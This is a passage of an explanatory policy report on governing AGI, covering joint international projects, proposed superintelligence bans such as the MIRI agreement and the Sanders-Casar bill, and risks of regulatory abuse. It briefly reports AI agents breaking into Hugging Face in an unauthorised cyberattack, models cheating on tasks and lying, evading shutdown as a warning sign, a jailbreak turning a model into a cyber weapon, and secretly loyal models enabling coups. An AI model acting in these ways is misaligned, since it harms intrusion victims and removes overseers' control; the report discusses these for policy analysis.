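The first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work people do, might become too powerful to regulate. *AGI and World Government*, from the research organisation Forethought, argues that the project's power over the rest of the world depends on how fast and for how long AI improves afterwards, and on how little the project relies on outsiders. Forethought thinks very fast and concentrated improvement is possible but far from certain.

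Owning an AI system gives governments information about it and authority over it, but does not make it controllable. A government laboratory would start with the same technical problem as OpenAI, which owned the agents that broke into Hugging Face and still took a week to discover what they had done.

### The designs

#### A laboratory like CERN

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is a popular model, but people use its name for different projects. The AI Safety Project that Ho and colleagues describe would give leading researchers computing power and access to advanced models for safety work. It might struggle to get access to the models from companies, and could draw safety researchers away from the laboratories that need them. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, wants to merge frontier AI efforts into a single secure and transparent project. *CERN for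 AI*, by the European think tank CFG, proposes a joint laboratory that would add a European competitor to the race, because the investment is too large for any one European government or company.

Belfield points out that particle physics has few military uses, so adversaries can work together at CERN. CERN's founding convention also bars military work and requires the laboratory to make its results generally available. A frontier AI laboratory with the same publication requirement would give its most dangerous methods to everyone.

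#### One exclusive facility

The investor Ian Hogarth proposed "The Island" in a 2023 *Financial Times* essay, *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*. It is a plan for experts to build the most powerful AI systems in a highly secure facility with no connection to outside networks. All other attempts to build such systems would be illegal, and nobody could sell a system "off-island" until its makers had proved it safe. Narrower AI would face ordinary regulation, much as new drugs do.

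Hausenloy and colleagues proposed an institution, MAGIC, based on a similar idea. MAGIC would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4 and try to make them provably safe before building anything stronger. If it failed, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Its scientists would work in separate groups, undergo background checks and risk prison for revealing secrets. Any country could join, and members would share the benefits, starting with scientific discoveries from narrow AI systems.

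Members would ban training runs above a set limit outside MAGIC. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a limit of 10^24 FLOP and expected cloud companies to enforce it, since those companies already track how much computing their customers use. But a developer with 128 advanced chips of its own could reach the limit in about seven and a half months without using a cloud company, at a site too small for satellites to find. MAGIC would therefore need a good chip registry, and Hausenloy and colleagues proposed a chip directory.

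#### A shared company like Intelsat

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a project modelled on Intelsat, an international organisation that owned a global network of communications satellites. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand would found the project with four countries important to the chip supply chain: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. China could join later as an ordinary member. Taiwan would not be a founder, to make Chinese membership more likely.

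The United States would hold 52% of the votes and could decide ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of at least six of the nine founders, so any four founders could block such a decision.

The project would hire one or more companies to build its models. Half of its computing would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and every founder's leaders would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. If the technology allowed it, the project would encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, so that unlocking them required two-thirds of the founders. These measures are meant to stop the United States from taking over the project once it has AGI. They would also give each founder a way to disrupt the project.

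Members would need the project's approval for any training run above 10^27 FLOP. That limit now looks much too high, since Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than a tenth of that compute. A company could keep working at the frontier without asking permission. The draft treaty lets the project change the limit, but the project would have to lower it immediately.

#### A partnership led by the United States

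Belfield models his partnership on the F-35 fighter aircraft, which the United States developed with allies and private contractors. Each partner's access to the technology depended partly on what it paid. Belfield admits that the programme became notorious for delays and overspending. In his AI version, the US government would probably make the final decisions after consulting its allies and the companies. Allies would have no formal votes, but they could withdraw.

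The project would begin with a pilot that ordered the next generation of chips in advance and used them to train a frontier model. If the pilot went well, members would pay for a bigger cluster and repeat the process. Private developers could keep training models, but chipmakers would sell the newest chips to the project first, and perhaps eventually only to the project. Developers could buy those chips once the project had moved on to the next generation.

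The main cluster would be in the United States, and the country's security services would protect it. Staff might have to accept intrusive questions about their finances, work in windowless rooms and give up tools such as Slack. Belfield expects such rules to hurt recruitment and slow research, so he thinks companies will not adopt them voluntarily.

#### A national project

A single government could impose the same security rules without sharing its secrets or negotiating with allies. Belfield compares a national project with an allied one and with private development. He ranks the national project first for security, below the allied project for legitimacy and safety, and last for peacefulness and resistance to misuse. He ranks private development first only for feasibility. These rankings are his own judgements.

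He doubts that the United States would nationalise its AI companies, because buying them would cost trillions of dollars and seizing them would bring long legal fights. A national project would more likely hire the companies.

| Design | Members | Who decides | Security | Private developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory like CERN | Varies by proposal | One vote per state, if it copied CERN | Would have to be much stricter than CERN's | Compete with it or merge into it |
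| Exclusive facility | Under MAGIC, any state | Member states; voting rules not settled | Isolated network and vetted staff | Banned above a compute limit |
| Company like Intelsat | Nine founders, then others | Votes by ownership, with 52% for the United States | Divided weights and shared off switches | Build models under contract; may own shares without votes |
| Belfield's partnership | The United States, allies and companies | Probably the US government | Main cluster guarded by US security services | Join the project or wait for new chips |
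| National project | One state | Its government | Vetting and secrecy under one government | Work under contract or come under state ownership |

### What CERN and Intelsat show about speed

The physicist Louis de Broglie proposed a European laboratory in December 1949, and CERN was formally established in September 1954. The United States committed to a global satellite system in May 1961 and signed the Intelsat agreement with its partners in August 1964. The dates and voting rules for Intelsat come from Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025).

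| | CERN | Intelsat |
|---|---|---|
| Founded | 1954, by 12 European states | 1964, by the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia |
| From first proposal to founding | Almost five years | A little over three years |
| First major equipment | An accelerator in 1957 | A satellite in April 1965 |
| Funding | By national income, with Britain and France each paying about 24% at first | Members invested capital and paid for use |
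| Votes | One per state; the budget needs two-thirds | By expected use, with 60.1% for the United States at first |
| Limit on the largest member | No state had to pay more than 25% | Important decisions needed another 12.5% of the votes |

Intelsat's rules also prevented deadlock. If members could not agree on a budget, contract or launch within 60 days, the United States needed only 8.5% of the vote from other members, instead of 12.5%. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it.

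The United States got its agreement quickly by negotiating with a few allies and promising to revise the terms later. It kept the talks away from the United Nations, where it feared Soviet delays and a rule of one vote per country. The permanent agreement took effect in 1973 and capped the American vote at 40%. Forethought would use the same method for AI, with permanent terms due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first.

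The method may be slower for AI. European governments considered threatening to build a rival satellite system, but realised their technology was not good enough. American AI companies, by contrast, depend on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories, which gives allies more power to hold out for better terms. The American company that managed Intelsat had also ordered the first satellite before the agreement existed.

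Even the two years between the American law that launched the negotiations and the 1964 agreement would be a long time in AI. A developer that completed a new generation of systems every 40 days would produce 18 in that time. If governments began negotiating a joint project only after someone had crossed the higher capability threshold, they would probably be too late.

Intelsat is a more encouraging precedent for the choice of technology. The telephone company AT&T planned medium-altitude satellites, which would probably have produced an international system sooner. The US government wanted satellites that stayed above one point on the Earth, because they could serve poorer countries with simpler ground stations, and Intelsat adopted that design. An AI project could similarly choose a slower method that was easier to control, provided no rival was close behind.

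### One project or several?

#### Racing

A single Western project would end most of the race between Western companies. But teams inside it might still compete, and a pacing law could slow several companies without merging them. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) adds that rivalry can improve safety, because companies examine each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible. In the public dispute between OpenAI and Anthropic over perplexity, for example, Anthropic had the knowledge and the motive to find faults in OpenAI's proposal.

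A joint project could lengthen or shorten the American lead over China. Suppose separate American companies would reach a dangerous capability in 18 months and China would reach it in 24. If the American companies pooled their chips and reached it in 12 months, their lead would grow from 6 months to 12, and they could use that time for safety work. If China then merged its own developers and needed only 16 months, the lead would shrink to 4. Bureaucracy could also cancel some of the American gain.

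Belfield replies that an allied project would alarm China less than a purely American one. Several governments would find it harder to plan a surprise attack in secret, and the project could share some of its safety evidence with China. That is a fair point against a national project, but it may not reassure a country that the allies had excluded and denied chips. The Soviet rival to Intelsat, launched in 1971, stayed small, but China is much closer to the United States in AI than the Soviet Union was in communications satellites.

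MAGIC would avoid this problem by including China from the start. Belfield considers such a project neither feasible nor desirable because of the risk of espionage.

#### Theft and sabotage

A single project has fewer systems to secure and more money to secure them. Suppose each of four companies has a 10% chance of losing its weights to a thief in a given year. The chance that at least one does is 34%, so a joint project would make theft less likely if it kept its own risk below that. But a thief would have more reason to attack it, and would probably get a more capable model.

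Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 people at its peak, as evidence that governments can keep secrets. Most of the public didn't know about the bomb, but Soviet spies did. Belfield takes one of those spies, the German-born British citizen Klaus Fuchs, as a warning about sharing secrets with allies, though he notes that several of the others were American.

Putting the whole project in one place also makes sabotage easier. MAGIC could use a small network of laboratories instead, and Forethought would spread data centres across several countries. Either arrangement would help the project survive an attack, but each new site would need guards and trustworthy staff.

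#### Pooled safety work

Researchers from rival companies could compare failures and share methods in a joint project without worrying about helping a competitor. The project could also give up some commercial performance to make its systems easier to control. *Taking control* (2023) argues that MAGIC could do this without joining a race because a global compute cap would limit everyone else.

If governments built the most capable systems together, there would be fewer independent attempts to make them safe, a problem nobody has solved. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that several research groups would probably make faster progress on safety than one. Their network would have fewer than ten laboratories, each choosing its own scientific direction, but this arrangement would make security and central control harder. Secrecy could also slow safety work, because outsiders could not check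 the results.

A joint project would also lose some of its safety advantage if it tried to stay far ahead. Forethought's 2026 design calls for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. Forethought accepts that AGI would arrive earlier in return for more control over when to stop. That trade is risky because progress would certainly speed up, while a pause would happen only if politicians later chose it.

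#### Shared benefits

Countries without a frontier developer would gain most from a joint project. Forethought's proposal would reserve 10% of the ownership for countries that followed the rules, dividing half of that equally and half by population. If 190 countries qualified and the project made $1 trillion a year in profit, the equal half would give each about $263 million a year. Non-members that broke the rules would lose their share and all AI-related trade.

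Companies could share benefits without merging, by selling access cheaply or paying a tax whose revenue governments distributed. Competition also usually lowers prices. The 2024 Forethought note warns that a monopoly would have less reason to sell its best systems, so people outside it might have worse access than they do now.

Forethought's publications reach different conclusions on the main question. The 2024 note says a single Western project would probably be harmful, mostly because it would concentrate power. The 2026 proposal tentatively favours an international project, partly because several democracies could restrain one another. Both express considerable doubt about their conclusions.

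The argument for a single project is strongest if only a few very large clusters can produce dangerous systems and AI improves rapidly once it does AI research. Falling training costs weaken the argument because governments have less need to pool their money and outsiders can more easily build a rival. Belfield's allied project could delay those outsiders by controlling new chips, but it could not stop them.

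### What governments have done

By December 2026, no government was publicly known to have founded such a joint project. In November 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. A year later, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which connects the Department of Energy's supercomputers and scientific data with AI models. He compared it to the Manhattan Project, but its purpose is to speed up scientific research. Private companies continued to build frontier models separately.

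Europe has moved closer to the CERN model, at least in name. According to CFG, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen promised a European AI Research Council to pool resources, "similar to the approach taken with CERN". In November 2025, the Commission opened a pilot called RAISE to support AI in science, with about €107 million. CFG urged it to develop general-purpose AI as well. The whole budget would buy roughly 4,000 advanced chips at $30,000 each, while a frontier cluster may hold 100,000.

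## Should building superintelligence be prohibited?

A joint project would still be an attempt to build superintelligence, but with governments in charge. Supporters of a prohibition think nobody should try to build it until people know how to control it, and some think nobody ever should.

### The case for a ban

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit, argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, four MIRI researchers (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) start from a weaker premise and argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a ban.

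Scher and colleagues start from the fact that developers do not write a model's goals into it, and cannot read a goal off its weights or edit one in. Developers have also failed at easier versions of the problem of controlling models. Users can still get around models' safeguards, and models still cheat on tasks and lie about it. Scher and colleagues expect much harder problems to appear only when a system is so capable that people could not recover from a failure, so developers would have to solve those problems without having practised on them.

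In their view, regulation would not solve this, because regulators do not know how to control a superintelligence either. An agency can require the best available tests, but a developer that passes them still has a rival close behind and a reason to build the next system.

The 10% figure comes from surveys and public guesses. In a 2023 survey of researchers from leading AI conferences, 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10% to 25%. Neither he nor the researchers had a way to calculate these numbers, and most of the researchers put the chance below 10%. But governments already guard against nuclear accidents that are far less likely and would kill far fewer people, so a rough figure may be enough to act on.

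Someone who accepts all this can still oppose a ban because they expect developers to learn how to control superintelligence in time, or because they think a ban would fail.

### Who wants what

People use "ban" for policies that differ mainly in how they end:

| Policy | When does it end? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban | Only if lawmakers repeal it | The superintelligence ban in the Sanders-Casar bill |
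| Conditional moratorium | When the world meets stated conditions | The MIRI agreement |
| Preparation for a later halt | The halt has not begun; governments build the means to impose one | Early stages of the MIRI plan |

The best-known campaign is for a conditional moratorium. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before there is broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely, and strong public support. More than 100,000 people had signed the statement by the end of 2025, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the retired US military chief Mike Mullen, Barack Obama's adviser Susan Rice and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office (2026) quoted it in a draft bill to stop the construction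 of AI data centres.

ControlAI, a London campaign group, focuses on legislators. By December 2025, more than 100 British MPs and peers had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. The call stops short of a ban, although the campaign's statement also warned that superintelligence would threaten national and global security. ControlAI's founder goes further in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026), urging governments not to wait for "another warning shot".

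Such broad support makes a ban easier to propose. But it is weak evidence of whether a ban would work, because most signatories of the Future of Life Institute's statement are not AI researchers, and signing it did not commit them to any particular law.

### The MIRI agreement

Scher and colleagues provide the most detailed design. MIRI's related *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, supplies some of the numbers missing from that design and differs on who would be in charge.

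#### Limits on training

The agreement would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Developers would need approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and could do smaller ones freely. Belfield estimates that training GPT-4 took about 20 times the upper limit. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train another with as much compute as DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

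The treaty draft adds a limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training, which includes any further training of an existing model. Without this limit, a developer could start from a published model and skip the most expensive stage of training. In an emergency, the head of the new agency could change the limits immediately, which would be far quicker than amending a statute. After 30 days, the agency's executive council would have to agree to the change.

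#### Chips

The treaty draft would require countries to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to a monitored site within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals.

A cluster exactly at the limit can perform 1.584 × 10^16 operations per second. Dividing each training limit by that speed shows how long an unregistered cluster would need to reach it:

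| Training limit | Running at full capacity | Running at 40% of capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP (approval needed) | 7 days | 18 days |
| 10^23 FLOP (post-training ban) | 73 days | 6 months |
| 10^24 FLOP (training ban) | 2 years | 5 years |

The chip limit protects the main training limit fairly well at first. Someone with 16 chips in a basement would probably need about five years to exceed the main training limit. But in under three weeks the same person could complete a training run that requires approval, and in six months they could exceed the post-training limit.

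The protection also weakens if algorithms improve. If their efficiency triples each year, a capability that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take about 1.1 × 10^23 in two years, and the basement cluster could finish that run in under seven months. The agency could lower the chip limit in response, but it would then have to register many more owners.

#### Research

Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well, because it makes training more efficient. If efficiency kept improving threefold a year, in about four years a legal training run of 10^24 FLOP would match what 10^26 FLOP can do today. A single invention can also bring sudden progress. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years' worth of progress at the usual rate.

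The restrictions would cover work that makes general-purpose AI more capable or makes cheating harder to detect, but would exempt specialised systems such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the forbidden work. Inspectors would look for illegal research by conducting interviews, using information from whistleblowers and checking approved training runs for unfamiliar methods.

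#### Members and violators

The United States and China would lead the agreement through an executive council, which could later admit other countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries would gain perhaps two years before someone else caught up. The two countries would therefore press nearly every other country to join, offering security and access to AI infrastructure and imposing sanctions if necessary.

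The treaty draft has a 15-member council instead, with five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council. A majority could order a short-notice inspection, so no country could veto one. Smaller countries would prefer this, but the United States and China would be harder to persuade.

Members would deny chips and chip-making equipment to countries that stayed out. They would respond to a project aimed at superintelligence with diplomacy, then sanctions, and finally whatever means they had to disrupt it. The agreement ultimately depends on a threat much like the one in *Superintelligence Strategy*, though the agreement's inspectors would reduce the risk of attacking a harmless project.

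#### How it would end

Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once researchers have a years-long record of solving alignment problems and agree that their methods would work on a superintelligence. They also want strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored project to build it. A joint project like MAGIC could therefore be the last stage of a ban instead of an alternative to it.

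This might take decades. Experts may never fully agree, because nobody can test a method on a superintelligence without first building one. A government losing patience would have a reason to accept weaker evidence.

#### The authors' doubts

Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that their proposed agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but they doubted it would remain so. The agreement relies on capable AI needing a lot of training compute, and they saw early signs that this was changing in models that do better by reasoning for longer after training.

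They also wanted governments to act before anyone trained an AI that could automate much of AI research. After that, inspectors would have to control how people used existing models, which would be much more intrusive. By Anthropic's measure, Claude already leads about a quarter of the company's research, so the agreement is probably less adequate now than when they wrote it.

They concede that the political will for their agreement does not exist, so they propose introducing the agreement in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

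### The Sanders-Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026, citing the attack on Hugging Face (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). He and Representative Greg Casar introduced it later that month. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development.

The definition of superintelligence changed within those three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's first summary, included AI that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which might have described models already on sale. The later version instead includes AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains", according to the announcement in the Orlando Advocate, *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Both versions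 also cover AI capable of disempowering humanity.

Nobody could develop, deploy, own or fund such a system. The HK01 news report *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*, from Hong Kong, adds that the ban extends to systems with warning signs of superintelligence, such as evading shutdown, unauthorised cyberattacks or self-improvement. Casar promised that "no one is coming to take away your ChatGPT", but OpenAI's agents have already shown one of these signs by carrying out an unauthorised cyberattack. The effect on existing products would depend largely on whether the regulator let a company remove the dangerous ability or made it withdraw the model.

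The pause would cover systems trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, a threshold that officials would adjust every year, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Developers could not train, modify or fine-tune those systems, or release any they had not yet released. Read literally, this could stop a company from retraining a model to fix a safety fault.

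A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would enforce the law. Companies would need a federal charter and would have to give officials access to their systems, staff and facilities, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. The department would approve advanced models before release. It could also order a company to disable a dangerous model or disconnect it from the internet, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

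Decision-makers who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Other employees could face a ten-year ban from the industry, and a company could lose its charter and its assets. These penalties are far more likely to deter a developer than Illinois's $3 million fine.

The pause would end only when the department was fully staffed and had written its rules. The president appoints the department's head, so a president could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or could appoint people who would approve almost anything.

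Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have endorsed the bill, but it was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The day after Democrats won both chambers in November, Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the bill's original backers, called for a pause and a ban to top the party's agenda. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it, and it would face the same risk of a veto as a pacing law.

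### Can a law define superintelligence?

A ban on AI that exceeds people "across most domains" is ambiguous, because a model could outperform the average adult in nearly every subject and still do worse than the best specialist in each. This ambiguity matters in a law that carries prison sentences, since American courts may strike down criminal laws that are too vague about what they forbid. Testing whether a system can disempower humanity is even harder, because nobody can safely run the experiment.

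The draft on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. An inspector therefore only has to count operations, and the definition of superintelligence matters much less.

This approach works well for enforcement, but it forbids a lot of harmless work. A weather service wanting to train a very large forecasting model would need a two-thirds vote of the agency's council to get an exemption. The approach also has the weaknesses of compute thresholds, which is why the MIRI design needs a research ban too.

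### Would rivals stop?

Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. The Sanders-Casar bill is open to this objection because it would bind American developers immediately but only direct the government to seek agreements with other countries. Amodei's estimate of the gap implies that Chinese developers would catch up within a year if American developers stopped completely.

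Common Dreams reported that Will Fithian, a statistics professor at Berkeley, wants the United States to stop training new frontier models immediately and then negotiate with China. That leaves very little time for negotiation, since even the Intelsat agreement, among friendly countries, took over three years.

The objection is weaker against a ban that begins only when China accepts the same limits and inspections. Leaders of AI companies have said they might accept one. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies were pausing too. In February, Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did, according to Sen. Bernie Sanders's office's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. (Slowing down is less than stopping, so he has not necessarily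 changed his mind.)

Leo McKee-Reid, who runs an AI safety start-up, argues that China also worries about extinction and that it is too early to give up on diplomacy. His argument is strongest if both governments fear losing control of their own systems, but neither has publicly offered to stop.

### What would a delay cost?

Amodei's second reason is that AI will bring great benefits. Supporters of superintelligence hope it will cure diseases and make discoveries that would otherwise take centuries. A halt would postpone these benefits, and some people who might have lived would die.

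About 60 million people die each year, out of about 8.2 billion alive. If superintelligence would prevent half of all deaths, a ten-year delay would result in 300 million deaths that it would have prevented, equal to 3.7% of the people alive. By this rough calculation, the delay would save more lives than it lost if it cut the risk of extinction by more than 3.7 percentage points.

| Deaths that superintelligence would prevent | Cut in extinction risk needed for a 10-year delay | For a 30-year delay |
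|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.7 points | 2.2 points |
| 50% | 3.7 points | 11 points |

If the risk is 10%, a ten-year halt that removed half of it would be worthwhile in both rows. A 30-year halt would not be worthwhile in the second row, even if it removed the whole risk. The case for delay is much stronger if we count the future generations that extinction would prevent. But a ban that merely drove the work into secret laboratories might not reduce the risk at all.

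The first row is probably more accurate, because a ban would leave today's models and many specialised medical systems in use, and we would lose only the benefits they could not provide. A permanent ban would keep adding to that loss after researchers had learned to control superintelligence, which is a good reason to prefer a conditional ban.

Amodei's remaining reason is that he thinks companies can build AI safely, which is his deepest disagreement with MIRI. In the passage Common Dreams quotes, he added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. If he is right about safety, a long halt gives up benefits for little extra safety, whereas his waiting periods and tests would only postpone the catastrophe if MIRI is right.

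### Policing research

Scher and colleagues propose restricting research, though they call such restrictions "controversial and normally a bad idea". Their proposal would make it a crime to pursue certain ideas in computer science, and officials would keep track of the people able to pursue them. Researchers would also have to guess which topics were banned, so many would probably avoid permitted topics close to them.

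The authors reply that governments already restrict nuclear research, but that precedent is mixed. In 1979, the US government got a court order to stop *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. A useful AI method would be even harder to contain, because it may fit in a few pages and needs no uranium.

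They also reply that letting the race continue is more dangerous to freedom, because if a company built a controllable superintelligence, between one and ten people could end up holding its power. This is a serious point if superintelligence is close, but if it is decades away, people would live under the restrictions for all that time to prevent something that was not imminent.

### What if the ban broke down?

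The MIRI agreement allows chips to keep running because most of their uses are harmless. A country that left the agreement could therefore start using them for training immediately. With 100,000 H100-class chips at 40% of capacity, it would pass the limit of 10^24 operations in about seven hours and finish a run of 10^26 operations in 29 days. Other countries would have less than a month to persuade or stop it.

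A long halt could make a breakdown more dangerous if factories kept producing chips for permitted uses. A country that resumed development would have more computing power than anyone had when the halt began, and perhaps better algorithms from secret research. Its first training run could produce a much larger jump in capability than developers would have made in a single step without a ban.

Destroying the chips and closing the factories would solve most of this. Scher and colleagues think a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose to keep the chips to balance safety, cost and political support, and they admit they may not have found the best balance. A council that ended the ban in an orderly way could raise the limit gradually. If it doubled the limit every six months, going from 10^24 to 10^26 would take over three years.

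### Getting ready to stop

Governments that are not ready for a ban could still prepare for one. Senator Josh Hawley's bill, S. 2938, would take a small step in this direction by setting up a federal programme to evaluate advanced AI and develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence if it seemed likely to arrive. Developers would have to take part before deploying their systems, and those that refused would face a fine of at least $1 million a day, according to the text on congress.wiki.

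MIRI does not recommend preparation as a substitute for stopping. In its treaty draft, it calls the situation "already clearly out-of-hand" and doubts that this will become much clearer before it is too late. Preparation could become an excuse for delay, especially if nobody says in advance what would trigger the halt.

But preparation would make some of the other promises more credible. Amodei's promise to stop would mean much more if his rivals had to stop too, and Hassabis's condition requires a way to know that others have paused. Both require records of who owns the chips. Those records would be useful even if governments never imposed a ban, and they get harder to compile every year that chips spread unrecorded.

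## Who would check a regulator with this much power?

A complete record of advanced chips would help a government stop a dangerous training run, but it would also show that government where its opponents do their computing. An agency whose strongest sanction is a $3 million fine cannot do much harm to a trillion-dollar company, no matter who runs the agency. The regulatory designs meant for AI above the higher capability threshold need far stronger powers, and officials could misuse all of those powers.

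An official who can block a training run can delay one company's model until a rival catches up. Inspectors who scan a private data centre's traffic for forbidden research could also scan it for political dissent. Whoever controls access to the most capable models decides who gets their military and economic advantages, which are already considerable. In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Goldstein writes that Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in supposedly secure networks. He also cites reports that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the US National Security Agency to work on offensive hacking.

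### The order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department took control of access to two models without any new law. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 with extra safeguards for public use. The order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

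Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. His letter applied "until further notice" and threatened criminal and civil penalties.

The government's reasons emerged second-hand, and Anthropic disputed them. According to David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, whose account Rozenshtein relays in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that could make Fable work as a cyber weapon. Sacks said Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that the demonstration it reviewed found a few minor,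 known flaws that other public models could also find.

The letter relied on two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets Commerce require a licence if a product might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

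Both grounds apply to exports, and it is doubtful that using a model over the internet is an export. The user sends a question and receives an answer, while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, Commerce advised that similar remote use of software was not an export. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought Commerce lacked this power.

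Commerce could reply that rivals can copy a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers. But the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the same rules exempt compiled software shown to foreigners inside the United States, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct its source code.

The order lasted 18 days. On 26 June, Lutnick let more than 100 American institutions use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). He withdrew the whole order on 30 June. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards and releases for future models, according to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. The government therefore gained influence over models that did not yet exist, without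 a vote in Congress.

At the government's request, OpenAI had meanwhile limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners. Altman said he didn't mind extensive safety testing, but he didn't "like the idea of the government picking the customers".

The government may have been right about the jailbreak, and if so, it was right to act quickly. But it did not publish its evidence at the time, so outsiders could not tell whether the order was a proportionate response, an overreaction or a punishment.

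### Capture by the companies

A regulator is captured when it starts to serve the companies it is supposed to control. This can happen without bribery, because the companies have most of the information, employ the people the regulator wants to hire, and care more about each rule than the public does. A licensing power makes capture more valuable to these companies, because a captured regulator can refuse licenses to their competitors. Between 1950 and 1974, the US Civil Aeronautics Board received 79 applications to start scheduled domestic airlines and approved none.

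Leading AI companies may write some of the rules before any agency exists. According to Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been meeting since July 2026 to set up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would, among other things, define how companies should report incidents. Görgen, a critic of the plan, notes that OpenAI left the Medicare break-in off the list of incidents it published with its own reporting protocol. The companies know more about such incidents than anyone else, so their standard could be good, but a government that copied it might also leave out whatever the companies had omitted.

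A company could also use a regulator against a competitor. Amazon, whose warning reportedly led to the June order, invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, but also sells its own AI models. There is no evidence that Amazon acted in bad faith, but an agency that acts on a private tip and publishes no reasons cannot easily show that it wasn't manipulated.

### Abuse by a government or faction

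In 1972, President Nixon's White House gave the head of the Internal Revenue Service a list of political opponents to investigate. He refused, and the Treasury Secretary supported him. Most abuses of state power need many people to cooperate, and any of them may refuse.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought argue that advanced AI could remove this obstacle. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, a leader who wanted to seize power would no longer have to persuade them to help. A head of state could deploy military systems that obeyed him personally. Someone at an AI developer could secretly train a model to serve them, and that model might pass its loyalty on to the successors it helped build. A small group could also have sole use of a model far better than any other at hacking, strategy and weapons design.

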